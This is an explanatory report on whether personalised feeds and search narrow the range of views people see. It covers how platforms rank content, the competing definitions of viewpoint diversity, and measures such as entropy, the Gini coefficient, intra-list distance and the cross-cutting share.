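# Personalisation and the Diversity of Views People See: Definitions, Measures and Evidence

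## Personalised feeds and search, and the claim that they narrow what people see

A recommender is a system that selects and orders items for a user, such as the posts in a social media feed, the articles beside a news story or the next video. Personalisation means using data about people to select or order those items differently for each of them. Search engines also personalise, though mostly to a lesser degree. Since about 2011, many writers and researchers have worried that personalisation gives people more of what they already like or believe and less of everything else. This narrowing is usually called a "filter bubble", a term from a book by the internet activist Eli Pariser. Researchers still dispute whether it happens. Miotto, Wan and Votta (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Filter bubbles*, point to evidence that casts doubt on both the existence of filter bubbles and their effects.

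### How a feed chooses

According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, Facebook, for example, first gathers the posts from a user's friends, the pages they follow and the groups they have joined, leaving out posts flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model reduces these to about 500. Other models then predict whether the user will scroll past each post, open it full-screen, or follow its link and stay on the linked site. The system uses these predictions to give each post a relevance score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It also mixes formats so that several videos don't appear in a row, but this rule doesn't depend on whose opinions the posts carry.

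Posts from accounts the user does not follow come through a separate system. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* draws on a portion of Facebook's public content and predicts, among other things, how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like or share it. The inputs are largely records of past behaviour, such as how many posts on a topic the user liked in the last 30 days or which posts they shared in the last 180.

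X, which has published code for its "For You" feed, ranks posts from followed and unfollowed accounts together. Each post gets a weighted sum of predicted responses. If P(a) is the predicted probability that the user takes action a (a like, a reply, a share), and w(a) is the weight the company puts on that action, then

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Suppose a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, using invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply and ignoring everything else. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so it ranks first. The formula has no term for political slant, but slant can still matter a great deal, because someone who has mostly liked conservative posts will get higher predicted likes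 for conservative posts, which will then rank higher. However, if replies count for a lot and people reply angrily to their opponents, ranking by engagement could show them more of the other side. It is hard to guess from the formula which effect is stronger.

Whatever the user does next becomes data for the following round, so a small initial lean could in principle grow.

### Inventory, exposure and engagement

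Three quantities in this process are easy to confuse. Inventory is everything the system could have shown the user at a given moment. Meta uses the word for all the new posts, or posts with new activity, that a person could see on opening Facebook. Exposure is what the system actually showed, whether or not the user read it. Engagement is what the user did with it, such as clicking, liking or sharing it.

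Narrowing can happen at each step. Suppose a quarter of the political posts in someone's inventory come from the other political side. The ranking might reduce that share to a fifth of the political posts they see, and their own clicks might reduce it to a tenth of those they read. The ranking then accounts for a third of the total drop, and the user's clicks for the rest. Researchers with only click records would see only the final figure of a tenth, and could easily attribute the whole drop to the algorithm.

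On Facebook, the inventory of posts available for ranking already depends on whom the user has befriended and followed. Ranking may also affect what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply gradually changes for everyone. This argument proposes a mechanism without estimating the size of its effect. If it is right, comparing two users of the same platform would miss part of the narrowing, because both would be drawing on the same altered supply.

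### How search differs

A search engine starts from a query, so it has less to guess about what the user wants. According to Google's *How Search works with your activity*, most searches return the same results for anyone who types the same query from the same location. Google describes personalisation, where it applies, mainly as reordering. Results the user will probably like move up, or a block of videos moves above the websites for someone who usually watches videos. Location, language and device type still affect results when personalisation is switched off, so two people can see different results without any filtering by taste.

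These are the company's own descriptions, and they cover several products that work quite differently. Google's Discover feed, for instance, shows articles without a query and selects them based on the user's past activity, much as a social media feed would. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* lists curated news feeds and personalised AI answers alongside ordinary results. In one of its examples, an AI answer uses tennis to explain physics to someone who often searches for tennis. That answer is personalised, but it does not obviously reduce the range of views the person sees.

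Search has become most personal in its AI answers. In January 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* announced that paying subscribers could let AI Mode, which writes answers in Search, draw on their Gmail and Google Photos. In November, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) announced the addition of Google Wallet, Google Drive and the Gemini app. Users have to opt in. With a list of links, one can ask how far personalisation has changed the order. An answer written for one person has no fixed list behind it, so "everything the system could have shown" is much harder to define.

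### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The idea of fully personalised news began as a hope. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined a software agent that would read every newspaper, catch every broadcast and write a personal summary, producing a newspaper "printed in an edition of one" (quoted in Elon University's collection of predictions). This became known as the "Daily Me". Negroponte didn't want it all the time. In another passage in the collection, he contrasts it with "The Daily Us", which has a crossword, a humour column and bargains in the ads, and imagines a knob for turning personalisation up or down with one's mood. An app called Dreambeans, described in *Google's latest experiment is now available to everyone* (Sood, 2026), now offers something fairly close to the Daily Me by making personalised stories from a user's email,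 calendar, photos and searches.

The law professor Cass Sunstein warned about the Daily Me in *Republic.com* (2001), though his claim was more careful than it is often taken to be. In an exchange of letters with the journalist James Fallows in *The New York Review of Books*, Sunstein said he had meant the Daily Me as a thought experiment, to show that a system of free expression needs both encounters that people did not choose or expect and experiences that they share. He thought that many people were using the internet to narrow their horizons, but denied having suggested that most were.

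In Sunstein's version readers do the filtering themselves, whereas in Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) software does it out of sight. The book's timing was partly due to Google, which began personalising results for everyone who used its search engine in December 2009. *Google Now Personalizes Everyone’s Search Results*, published by Search Engine Land at the time, reported that people no longer had to opt in, though they could opt out. In his best-known example, Pariser asked friends to search for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution. Links to the uprising were prominent on one friend's first page of results and absent from another's. Later that year the journalist Jacob Weisberg had five associates of differing politics run political searches and found only minor differences, none of which looked ideological. Both tests were too small to settle much. Pariser's also didn't show that either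 friend got a narrow set of results, because two people's results can differ without being narrow.

*Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), by Albert, Leysen and colleagues, identifies several complaints in Pariser's book. One is self-confirmation, in which personalisation acts as "invisible autopropaganda, indoctrinating us with our own ideas" and amplifies people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Another is that people lose the chance encounters that bring insight and learning. A third is that news about sex, power and gossip gets through the filter most easily.

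A feed can narrow what people see without confirming their existing views. A feed of celebrity gossip doesn't confirm anyone's political views, and if everyone gets the same gossip, personalisation has little to do with the narrowing. A reader could also get an even mix of left and right on the three topics they already follow and never come across a fourth. Most political studies look for self-confirmation, so evidence against it does little to answer the complaint that personalisation reduces chance encounters.

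### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and selective exposure

People often use "filter bubble" interchangeably with two older terms, "selective exposure" and "echo chamber". Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose material that agrees with their views. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear their own views repeated, whatever the cause. A filter bubble occurs when algorithmic personalisation narrows what people see.

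Someone who buys only the newspaper they agree with is practising selective exposure, and a mailing-list discussion group whose dissenters have all left is an echo chamber. Neither requires a personalisation algorithm. A filter bubble exists only if personalisation removes something the person would otherwise have seen. Albert and colleagues draw a similar distinction, attributing selective exposure and echo chambers mainly to the user and the filter bubble mainly to the recommender.

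In practice, the effects of a user's choices are hard to separate from those of the recommender, because recommenders learn from choices. If a user skips every post from a conservative cousin and the feed then stops showing the cousin, both the user and the recommender have contributed. To tell how much each contributed, one has to compare the resulting feed with what the user would have seen if the recommender had not responded to the skipping.

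### Three things that studies call a filter bubble

Even researchers who deliberately use the term "filter bubble" study different things. Albert and colleagues searched four databases for empirical work on filter bubbles from 2011 to the end of 2024 and screened 626 distinct papers down to 116. They analysed 40 of these closely, in rounds of ten, until further papers added no new ideas. They found three recurring types.

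The first is the *algorithmic exposure bubble*, where researchers look for narrowness in the recommender's output. In a 2023 study, for example, Michiels and colleagues measured the range of topics and politics in recommendations on two news websites. They compared recommendations based on popularity with those based on collaborative filtering, which suggests what people with similar histories have read.

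In the *user-behaviour-narrowing bubble*, people click, read or watch a narrow range of items. Anwar and colleagues (2024), for instance, modelled users and a recommender responding to each other over many rounds, and measured the variety of what the users consumed.

In a *preference-reinforcement bubble*, users' own tastes or opinions harden or shift over time. Gausen and colleagues (2022) compared four ranking algorithms in a model that included users' social surroundings and tracked their preferences. This type of bubble is the closest to Pariser's autopropaganda and to the echo chamber.

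The first two types correspond to exposure and engagement, while the third concerns what people think. A finding about one type does not carry over to the others. For example, a recommender can offer a wide range of material to someone who clicks on only a narrow part of it, and a month of narrow reading may not change a person's opinions. A single study can cover more than one type, as Gausen and colleagues' does. Albert and colleagues think much of the apparent contradiction in the literature comes from comparing results across types. That seems right as a partial explanation, which is all they claim for it. They chose papers for variety, so their sample can't show how common each type is.

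Many of the 40 papers model a single exchange, such as one query and one page of results. Such a study can show that results are narrow, but showing that they are narrowing requires repeated observation over time. Researchers also vary the algorithm far more often than the page layout, the stock of available items or the decisions of editors.

### Narrower than what?

Every claim about narrowing depends on a comparison, which is often unstated. Suppose 70% of the political posts in a woman's personalised feed agree with her. If she mostly follows people who think as she does, the figure for a feed without any algorithm might be 80%. For a newspaper's front page, it might be 50%. Her personalised feed is then wider than the feed without an algorithm but narrower than the front page, so two careful studies could reach opposite conclusions by using different comparisons. The comparison is explicit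 in some studies. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, 2026) tested AI answers placed above conventional search results against the conventional results alone.

A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, is an obvious comparison for a personalised feed, and platforms offer one, such as Facebook's "Following" option. Meta explains that choosing this option also removes recommended content from accounts the user doesn't follow. The switch therefore changes both the order of posts and which posts can appear, so a difference between the two feeds could come from either change. A chronological feed also shows more posts from accounts that post more often.

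Much of the nostalgia in this debate comes from comparing personalised feeds with a front page chosen by an editor. A front page gives every reader the same items, so it provides the shared experiences that Sunstein wanted. The range of views on it depends on the editor, and a partisan paper may have a narrower range than most feeds.

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of personalisation is to compare a personalised ranking with an unpersonalised ranking of the same items. Google provides an unpersonalised ranking through a "Try without" link at the bottom of a personalised results page. Researchers often use a ranking by popularity instead. This removes the personal data but introduces another kind of narrowness, because everyone sees the same few popular items. Whether that counts as less diverse depends on whether one measures diversity within each person's list or across the whole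 audience.

The last candidate is what users would choose unaided. Albert and colleagues discuss an experiment that compared people's browsing when a new browser tab showed recommendations and when it was blank. Another study compared users who followed a site's recommendations with users who ignored them. The first design is better because people who ignore recommendations may have had different tastes from the start.

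## What "diversity of views" can mean

A feed can be more diverse than the alternative in one sense and less diverse in another, so choosing a comparison does not settle whether the feed is narrow. Researchers often don't say which sense they mean. *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity* (Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 206 journal articles on media diversity from the two decades to 2018. Of the articles that used the words "diversity" or "pluralism", 78% of the theoretical ones gave a definition, but only 54% of the empirical ones did. Readers of the other 46% of empirical articles have to infer from the method which kind of diversity the results describe.

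### Sources, content and exposure

*Deconstructing the diversity principle* (Napoli, 1999) splits diversity into three parts, and media scholars still often cite this split. Source diversity concerns who supplies the news, including the number of outlets and who owns them. Content diversity is the range of ideas, viewpoints or kinds of material published, either across outlets or within one. Exposure diversity is the range of what people consume.

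Media scholars use "exposure diversity" for what audiences select from everything available, according to *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018). The word "exposure" can mislead here, because this meaning is closer to engagement than to what a system showed.

Media policy long assumed that more owners would mean more varied content, and that more varied content would lead people to consume a wider range. Karppinen, in *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity*, points out that limits on media ownership make sense largely because of these assumptions, yet researchers have struggled to establish even the first. Ten separately owned outlets can all print the same news agency report. The second assumption is weak because people can ignore most of what is on offer. A country may have a thousand news sites, but a reader may visit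 only two of them, or rely on a feed that draws on four.

Regulators have run into the same difficulty. In 2004 a US appeals court faulted the Federal Communications Commission, the American media regulator, for neglecting how many people each outlet reached. By 2010 the Commission was asking whether to judge the diversity of viewpoints by what people consume instead of by what is available. Napoli (2011), in *Diminished, Enduring, and Emergent Diversity Policy Concerns in an Evolving Media Environment*, notes that this would be a drastic change, since most available content has such a small audience that it would barely affect a measure based on consumption. A measure of supply, however, would miss a recommender's effect on what people see.

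### Variety, balance and disparity

Suppose one has decided to look at content. It is still unclear what would make one set of articles more diverse than another. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how ecologists, economists, energy planners and others use the word, and found that they all rely on some combination of three properties:

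- Variety is the number of categories. A reader who sees articles by supporters of five parties gets more variety than one who sees articles by supporters of three.
- Balance is how evenly the items are spread across the categories. If 96 of 100 articles support one party and each of four other parties gets a single article, there is variety but very little balance.
- Disparity is how different the categories are from each other. Five parties that all split off from the same movement last year offer less of it than five with separate histories and programmes.

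More of any of these means more diversity if the others stay the same, but often they don't. In Stirling's example, twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Disparity alone isn't enough either. A country that gets 90% of its energy from one of three very different sources might reasonably count as less diverse than one that relies equally on three more similar sources.

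Choosing the categories causes the most trouble. Researchers must decide which differences are large enough to matter before they can count categories, so every count of variety depends on a judgement about disparity. "Renewable energy" can be counted as one category or split into wind, solar, hydro, tidal and several more. Similarly, dividing the conservative press into five schools of thought while putting the whole left-wing press in one category will make conservative readers' news diets look highly varied. Any formula that combines the three properties also has to weight them, and Stirling doubts that any single set of weights could suit every purpose. Loecherbach and colleagues think media researchers should pay more attention to balance and disparity.

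### In proportion or in equal shares

Stirling's balance is highest when every category gets the same share. This standard is contentious for political views, since some have far more supporters than others. The communication scholar Jan van Cuilenburg distinguished two standards in *On competition, access and diversity in media, old and new* (1999). Under *reflective* diversity, each view gets room in proportion to its weight in society. Under *open* diversity, every view gets equal room. If one of five parties has 5% of the voters, reflective diversity gives it 5% of the coverage and open diversity gives it 20%. Coverage can fully meet both standards only when all views are equally common.

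The main complaint about reflective diversity is that it favours whoever is already strong. Karppinen argues that coverage in proportion to existing support tends to affirm existing power and keep marginal voices marginal. A new party with few supporters would get little coverage, which might make it harder to gain more supporters.

Open diversity avoids this, but someone has to decide which views deserve equal room. Without some limit, a theory with a few hundred believers gets as much space as a view held by half the country. *Responsive diversity* (2020) nevertheless calls the reflective standard obsolete and builds on the open one, adding that journalists should respond to citizens' concerns by putting information into perspective. That addition doesn't settle which claims to include, but it helps somewhat, because a newspaper can give two claims equal space and still report that the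 evidence for one of them is poor.

Reflective diversity requires a reference point, because views have to be represented in proportion to something. In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) mention the sizes of parties in government and official population statistics as possible reference points, and stress that choosing between them is itself a value judgement. For example, if half the public but only a fifth of parliament supports a policy, its supporters could be due either 50% or 20% of the coverage, depending on the reference point.

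Some ordinary words also have specific meanings in this literature. Karppinen describes a scheme by the media theorist Denis McQuail in which "equality" means giving all views equal access and "openness" means valuing new ideas and voices for their own sake.

### What to count

Van Cuilenburg, quoted by Loecherbach and colleagues, defines content diversity as "heterogeneity of media content in terms of one or more specified characteristics". The definition works for nearly any study because researchers choose the characteristic. Common choices are outlets, topics, political leanings, the people quoted, frames and arguments. Characteristics that are easier to count tend to reveal less about views.

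Outlets are easy to count, but their number doesn't measure how many arguments a reader sees. Suppose ten outlets run a minister's statement that a new border fence will stop smugglers, and add nothing to it. Someone who reads all ten has seen one argument. A reader of a single newspaper could see four if it printed the minister's case alongside a farmer's complaint about divided land, an engineer's estimate of the cost and a lawyer's doubts about whether the fence is legal.

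Counting the people quoted seems to come closer to counting views, and some evidence supports this. In *Actor diversity and viewpoint diversity*, Masini and Van Aelst (2017) analysed 642 articles about immigration from six Flemish newspapers. They counted how many of eleven kinds of people each article quoted or paraphrased, and how many viewpoints on immigration it contained. Articles with more kinds of people tended to contain more viewpoints. An earlier study by Voakes and colleagues (1996), which Masini and Van Aelst discuss, found that neither kind of diversity ensures the other. The two results are compatible, because a tendency allows many exceptions, such as an article that quotes several kinds of people who all agree.

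The Flemish study also shows how much a count of viewpoints depends on the categories used. Its coders began with eleven viewpoints, including immigration as an economic threat and as a cultural threat. The researchers then merged these into three: negative views, portrayals of migrants as victims, and positive views. An article that warned about both jobs and national culture therefore counted as containing one viewpoint instead of two. With finer categories, the study might have found a weaker or stronger link between people and viewpoints.

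A frame is the angle a story takes. Many researchers use Robert Entman's definition, in which framing means selecting some parts of reality and making them more prominent, and so defining a problem, its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) uses a standard set of 15 frames, illustrated with real headlines on migration. "Strict immigration law unfairly targets Hispanics" belongs to the fairness and equality frame, and "Two charged in deaths of illegal immigrants in truck" to crime and punishment. Frames capture differences that counts of outlets and speakers miss, since two newspapers can agree about a policy and still describe different problems.

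Articles that share a frame can still take opposite positions. In the economic frame, one article might argue that migrants push wages down and another that they keep hospitals staffed. Software also often misidentifies frames. Dattawad and colleagues used a classifier that gave each article only its most prominent frame. It was right for 67% of articles in its original test set and 53% in a set of Portuguese news articles.

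Arguments are closest to what most people mean by "views", but they are the hardest to count. Two articles may reach the same conclusion for entirely different reasons. The count again depends on how the categories are defined, since "migrants lower wages" and "migrants lower wages for builders" could be treated as one argument or two.

### The limits of left and right

Many political studies place outlets or articles on a scale from left to right instead of examining their arguments. This works tolerably well in a country with two large parties that disagree about most things, but less well where there are more parties and they divide differently on different questions.

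In a hypothetical parliament with four parties, the Social Democrats want higher taxes and less immigration, the Greens want higher taxes and more immigration, the Nationals want lower taxes and less immigration, and the Liberals want lower taxes and more immigration. If "left" and "right" refer to taxes, a feed split evenly between Social Democratic and National articles is balanced, but it presents only the case for less immigration. Placing the parties by their immigration policies would fix this, but the scale would then be useless for a debate about taxes.

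Cross-cutting exposure, meaning exposure to material from the other political side, has the same problem. A Green voter in this country faces three other parties, and which of them is "the other side" depends on the issue. Measuring how many parties appear, and how evenly, suits a multi-party system better, but it still misses disagreements within parties and any view that no party holds.

Even with two parties, researchers often score the outlet instead of the article. A left-leaning newspaper's football report then counts as left-wing material, and so does a guest column in which a conservative attacks the paper's position. The middle of the scale also differs between countries. A health policy considered moderate in one country can be radical in another, so equal numbers of left and right articles don't represent the same range of views everywhere.

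### One person's list and the whole audience's

Diversity can mean how varied the items shown to one person are (individual diversity) or how varied the items shown to everybody are, taken together (aggregate diversity).

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that can illustrate both individual and aggregate diversity. Someone who searches for "orange" might mean the colour, the fruit, the telecoms company, the Dutch royal family or a river in Namibia. A page of results that covers all five has high individual diversity. If the search engine instead guesses which meaning each person wants and shows only that, every page is narrow. But fruit growers see fruit and royalists see the royal family, so all five meanings still appear across the audience, and aggregate diversity can be as high as before.

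In politics the difference matters more. A platform could truthfully report that it showed equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing material, even if every user saw only one of the two. If everyone instead sees the same varied front page, individual diversity is high but aggregate diversity is low, because thousands of other articles reach nobody. Personalisation can easily raise aggregate diversity while lowering individual diversity, because serving many separate tastes uses more of the catalogue. Fears about filter bubbles mostly concern individual diversity. Sunstein's worry about losing shared experiences concerns a third property, which is how much one person's list overlaps with another's.

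### What the people building recommenders mean

Vrijenhoek and colleagues examined whether organisations with a public duty to offer diverse material agree on what that is. For *Diversity of What?*, they interviewed twelve people at three Dutch public service organisations between December 2022 and March 2023. Six worked for a broadcaster, four for a library and two for a news organisation, and all three organisations were building a recommender or considering one. The researchers also gave each interviewee 15 items from the organisation's field, such as books or news articles, and asked them to pick a diverse selection of five while explaining their reasoning aloud. The researchers deliberately left "diverse" undefined.

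Nearly everyone tried to balance topics and categories. Beyond that, their answers differed, even within one organisation. One interviewee at the broadcaster used "diversity" in something close to the aggregate sense, saying that with personalisation "we don't want people to all get the same thing recommended". The same person used "pluralism" for looking at one topic from different perspectives, and added that among colleagues "those two things kind of mix". A team that mixes them could use personalisation to make people's lists differ more and count this as progress towards covering more perspectives.

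Some interviewees looked for diversity within a single item, such as a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. The news organisation similarly saw diversity mainly as part of reporting, and thought each story should contain several perspectives before it reaches a recommender.

Others thought about the user, and here the aims conflicted. The broadcaster wants viewers to recognise themselves in its programmes, but also to encounter people unlike them and ideas unlike their own. For a Muslim teenager in a small town, a drama about Muslim teenagers might serve the first aim, while almost any other programme might serve the second. Interviewees also sometimes wanted less variety. The news organisation, for instance, would recommend only items that met its quality standard.

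Several interviewees described single items as diverse because of their subject, such as books or programmes with LGBTQ themes. Stirling objects that diversity is a property of a whole collection, and that people who praise one option as "diverse" sometimes favour it for other reasons. The interviewees' shorthand makes some sense, since adding a rare kind of item to a list usually makes the list more varied. But this no longer holds once the list is full of such items, and the shorthand only suits users from the majority, for whom these items are unfamiliar.

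Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition is unlikely and that each organisation should work out and state its own. Their evidence of disagreement is strong because the organisations had similar missions and were all in one small country. It can't show which meanings are most common or important, because there were only twelve interviewees, nine of them men and eleven white, and the 15 items influenced what came to mind. Later work has increased the number of possible meanings. For example, Dattawad and colleagues proposed that recommenders diversify frames, because earlier systems had concentrated on features such as news category and sentiment.

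### Ten articles on a migration bill

Suppose a parliament is debating a bill to halve immigration, and a news app has ten articles about it, each from a different outlet. Five outlets lean left and five lean right. Polls show that 80% of the public support the bill and 20% oppose it. Each article makes one argument.

| Articles | Position | Argument | Frame | People quoted | Outlets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
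| 1–6 | For | The bill will protect wages | Economic | Ministers, opposition politicians, union leaders, economists | 3 left, 3 right |
| 7–8 | For | The bill will ease the housing shortage | Capacity and resources | Ministers | 1 left, 1 right |
| 9 | Against | Employers won't find enough staff | Economic | An employer | 1 right |
| 10 | Against | The bill is unfair to families waiting to be reunited | Fairness and equality | An immigrant | 1 left |

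The ten articles come from ten different outlets, so the set is as diverse as it can be by outlet. If one company owns six of those outlets, though, counting owners gives five sources instead of ten. The set is evenly balanced by political leaning. It has no diversity of topic because all ten articles cover the same one, and a recommender designed to vary topics might show a reader one of them and fill the other places with sport and science.

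The set is also diverse when measured by speakers, with six kinds. But four of the six, from ministers to economists, appear in articles that make the same argument about wages. The ten articles use three frames, and seven articles use the economic one. Those seven are the six wage articles and Article 9, which comes to the opposite conclusion about the bill.

If we count arguments, the variety is four and the balance is poor, with a split of six, two, one and one. Disparity is a matter of judgement. The wage and housing arguments both concern competition for something scarce, and a researcher who treats them as one argument would count three arguments, split eight, one and one.

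Eight articles support the bill and two oppose it, which matches public opinion exactly, so the set meets the reflective standard. It fails the open standard, which would require five on each side. If the open standard is applied to the four arguments instead of the two positions, each argument should get two or three articles. Applying the reflective standard to the arguments would require another poll, because this one measured only whether people support the bill, not why.

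None of the ten articles meets the standard of diversity within an item. One article that set out all four arguments would give a reader more of them than the six pieces about wages combined.

So far this describes what the app has available. Now suppose it shows each reader only two articles and divides its audience into five equal groups. Three groups each get a different pair of wage articles, one gets both housing articles, and the last gets articles 9 and 10. All ten articles reach somebody, so aggregate diversity is as high as the inventory allows, but four readers in five see only one argument. If the app instead showed everyone articles 1 and 10, every reader would see one argument for the bill and one against, but nobody would hear about housing or staff shortages.

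If the app's editor added an eleventh article, one supporting the bill would better meet the reflective standard, since nine out of eleven is closer to 80% than eight out of eleven, while one opposing the bill would better meet the open standard.

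## How diversity of exposure is measured

Researchers have at least half a dozen ways to measure the political diversity of a feed, such as one with eight left-leaning items and two right-leaning ones. When the feed or its reader changes, one measure can rise while another falls.

### Entropy and the effective number of categories

Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory, measures how evenly items are spread over categories. If p(i) is the share of items in category i, then

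H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

where Σ means adding up over all the categories. The unit is the bit. In the feed of eight and two, the left items contribute 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.26 and the right items 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46, which makes 0.72 bits. A feed of only left items scores 0, and an even split scores 1 bit, the most that two categories allow. When the shares describe what one person was shown, H is that person's exposure entropy.

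Most people find entropy in bits hard to interpret, so ecologists often convert it into an "effective number" of categories by raising 2 to the power of H. This feed has an effective number of 1.65, so it is as diverse as a feed with 1.65 equally common categories would be. The four arguments in the articles on the migration bill, split six, two, one and one, have an effective number of 2.97, so they are about as diverse as three equally common arguments.

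Effective numbers are also easier to compare than entropy values. Van Dam (2019) explains in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* that pooling two collections with the same pattern of shares but no categories in common doubles the effective number, while entropy rises by one bit, whatever its starting value. A rise from 1 to 2 bits and a rise from 4 to 5 bits therefore both mean that diversity has doubled, although entropy increases by 100% in the first case and 25% in the second.

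Entropy combines variety and balance but leaves out disparity. It is highest when all categories have equal shares, so using it means adopting the open standard of diversity. A list with eight items from one side and two from the other scores 0.72 out of a possible 1, even if public opinion is split the same way. Researchers who want a different target can measure how far a list diverges from it, and some derive the target from a democratic ideal.

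People who read little will tend to have low entropy even if nothing is filtering their news. Someone who reads two articles at random from a large, evenly split supply has a 50% chance of getting two from the same side, so such readers average 0.5 bits of entropy, although the supply has 1 bit. A system that only gets people to read more can therefore appear to broaden their reading. In the *Washington Post* experiment on AI answers in search, Lee checked for this by drawing two articles or answers at random from each eligible reader's record and comparing only those.

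Entropy can also connect individual and aggregate diversity. Van Dam describes how ecologists split the diversity of a forest into the average diversity within each plot and the diversity between plots. If we treat readers as plots, and each sees the same number of items, then

aggregate effective number = average effective number within a reader × effective number of different news diets

The average effective number here is calculated by averaging readers' entropies and converting the result to an effective number. If half the public sees only left items and half only right ones, each person's entropy is 0 and their effective number is 1. The aggregate entropy is 1 bit and the aggregate effective number is 2, so there are two entirely different diets. If everyone sees the same mix of eight items from one side and two from the other, the aggregate effective number is 1.65 and each reader's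 is also 1.65, so there is one diet.

### The Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and recommender researchers use it to measure how unequally attention is spread over topics or items. Suppose there are n categories, arranged from the smallest share to the largest, and p(k) is the kth share in that order. In the version that runs from 0 to 1,

G = Σ (2k − n − 1) × p(k) ÷ (n − 1)

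The Gini score runs from 0, when all categories have equal shares, to 1, when a single category has everything, so a higher score means less diversity. A feed with eight items from one category and two from the other scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Unlike entropy, the Gini depends on categories that nobody sees. If a researcher adds a "centre" category and the feed has no centrist items, the entropy stays at 0.72 bits but the Gini rises from 0.6 to 0.8. This helps researchers measure how much of a fixed catalogue goes unread, but it makes Ginis hard to compare across studies that use different lists of categories.

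Lee reports both measures for an experiment that sorted articles into 58 topics. For the average reader, AI answers lowered the Gini from 0.953 to 0.940, a fall of about 1%, while the effective number of topics rose from 4.58 to 5.55, or 21%. For the whole audience's combined reading, the Gini fell by 8% and the effective number rose by 5%. The change therefore looks larger at the aggregate level when measured by the Gini, but larger within individuals when measured by the effective number. I would trust the effective numbers more here, because nearly everyone reads about only a few of the 58 topics in five weeks, which leaves individual Ginis clustered near 1.

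The effective number also measures the variety of topics, not viewpoints, so a reader whose number went up may have read about more subjects from the same political side.

### Distances between items

Entropy and the Gini treat any two categories as equally different. Recommender researchers often prefer to start from the distance between two items, which might come from their topics, their wording or their positions on a political scale. The most common measure is intra-list distance, the average over all pairs in a list:

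ILD = sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ number of pairs

In a feed with eight items from one side and two from the other, 16 of the 45 possible pairs contain items from opposite sides. If those pairs have a distance of 1 and same-side pairs have a distance of 0, the average distance between items is 0.36.

The average distance between pairs of articles can rise even when a list becomes less varied. If ten articles are spaced equally on a scale from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right), the average is 0.41. If the list instead contains five copies of one far-left article and five copies of one far-right article, the average is 0.56. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, proved that choosing items to maximise this average can produce duplicates, and found that it readily did so with data on films and Amazon products. A news recommender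 built to maximise political distance could leave out centrist articles altogether.

Dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items, avoids this. It is 0.11 for the evenly spaced articles and 0 for the copies. However, a single pair of near-identical articles brings it close to 0, even if the other eight are varied. Our feed of eight and two also gets the same score as a feed of ten left items. Ohsaka and Togashi conclude that dispersion is often good for choosing a varied list but not necessarily for measuring how varied a list is, and that the average is unsuitable for both.

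Rao's quadratic entropy, also called Rao-Stirling diversity, adds disparity to the shares of each category. If d(i, j) is the distance between categories i and j, then

Q = Σ d(i, j) × p(i) × p(j)

over all pairs of different categories. This is the average distance between two items drawn at random, if one puts the first item back before drawing again. Suppose one feed is split evenly between two parties at distance 1 and another between two parties at distance 0.2. Both have an entropy of 1 bit, but Q is 0.5 for one and 0.1 for the other.

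With a distance of 1 between left and right, the feed of eight and two scores 0.32 if the sum includes each pair in both orders, as in the formula given by *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*. Van Dam's worked example counts each pair once, which would give 0.16, so published values can differ by a factor of two because of the counting method alone.

Adding distances doesn't always change the overall result. When every distance is 1, Q reduces to the Gini-Simpson index, the chance that two randomly drawn items belong to different categories. *Can technology life-cycles be indicated by diversity in patent classifications?* compared the two measures for solar-cell patents from 1975 to 2012 and found the same cycles in both, though they were weaker when distances were included. When distances matter, they can bring back the problem with the average. A feed split equally between left, centre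 and right, at positions 0, 0.5 and 1, scores 0.44, while one split equally between left and right scores 0.5.

Van Dam raises a more basic objection, that distances between pairs don't show what each pair has in common. His example uses industries and occupations, but it applies equally well to articles and arguments. If three articles have three arguments each, and all three share one argument and nothing else, the set contains seven distinct arguments. If each pair shares a different argument instead, the set contains six. In both sets, any two articles share one of their five distinct arguments, so all the distances are equal and Q is the same. Telling the sets apart requires counting the distinct arguments across each whole set.

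### The cross-cutting share

None of these measures depends on who is reading. Turn the feed of eight left and two right items into its mirror image, two left and eight right, and the entropy is still 0.72 bits and the effective number still 1.65. For a left-leaning reader, though, the feed has changed completely. The cross-cutting share reflects this:

cross-cutting share = cross-cutting items ÷ (like-minded items + cross-cutting items)

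The share of items from the opposing side goes from 20% to 80%. This share doesn't measure variety, since the eight right-wing items could all be the same article. A higher share also isn't always better, because at 100% the reader never sees their own side's case.

A side's measured share of the feed depends heavily on whether researchers count neutral items. If the feed also contains ten items with no political slant, the two right-wing items are 20% of the partisan items but 10% of all items. If a recommender replaced half of the partisan items on each side with holiday photos, the right-wing share would stay the same among partisan items but halve among all items.

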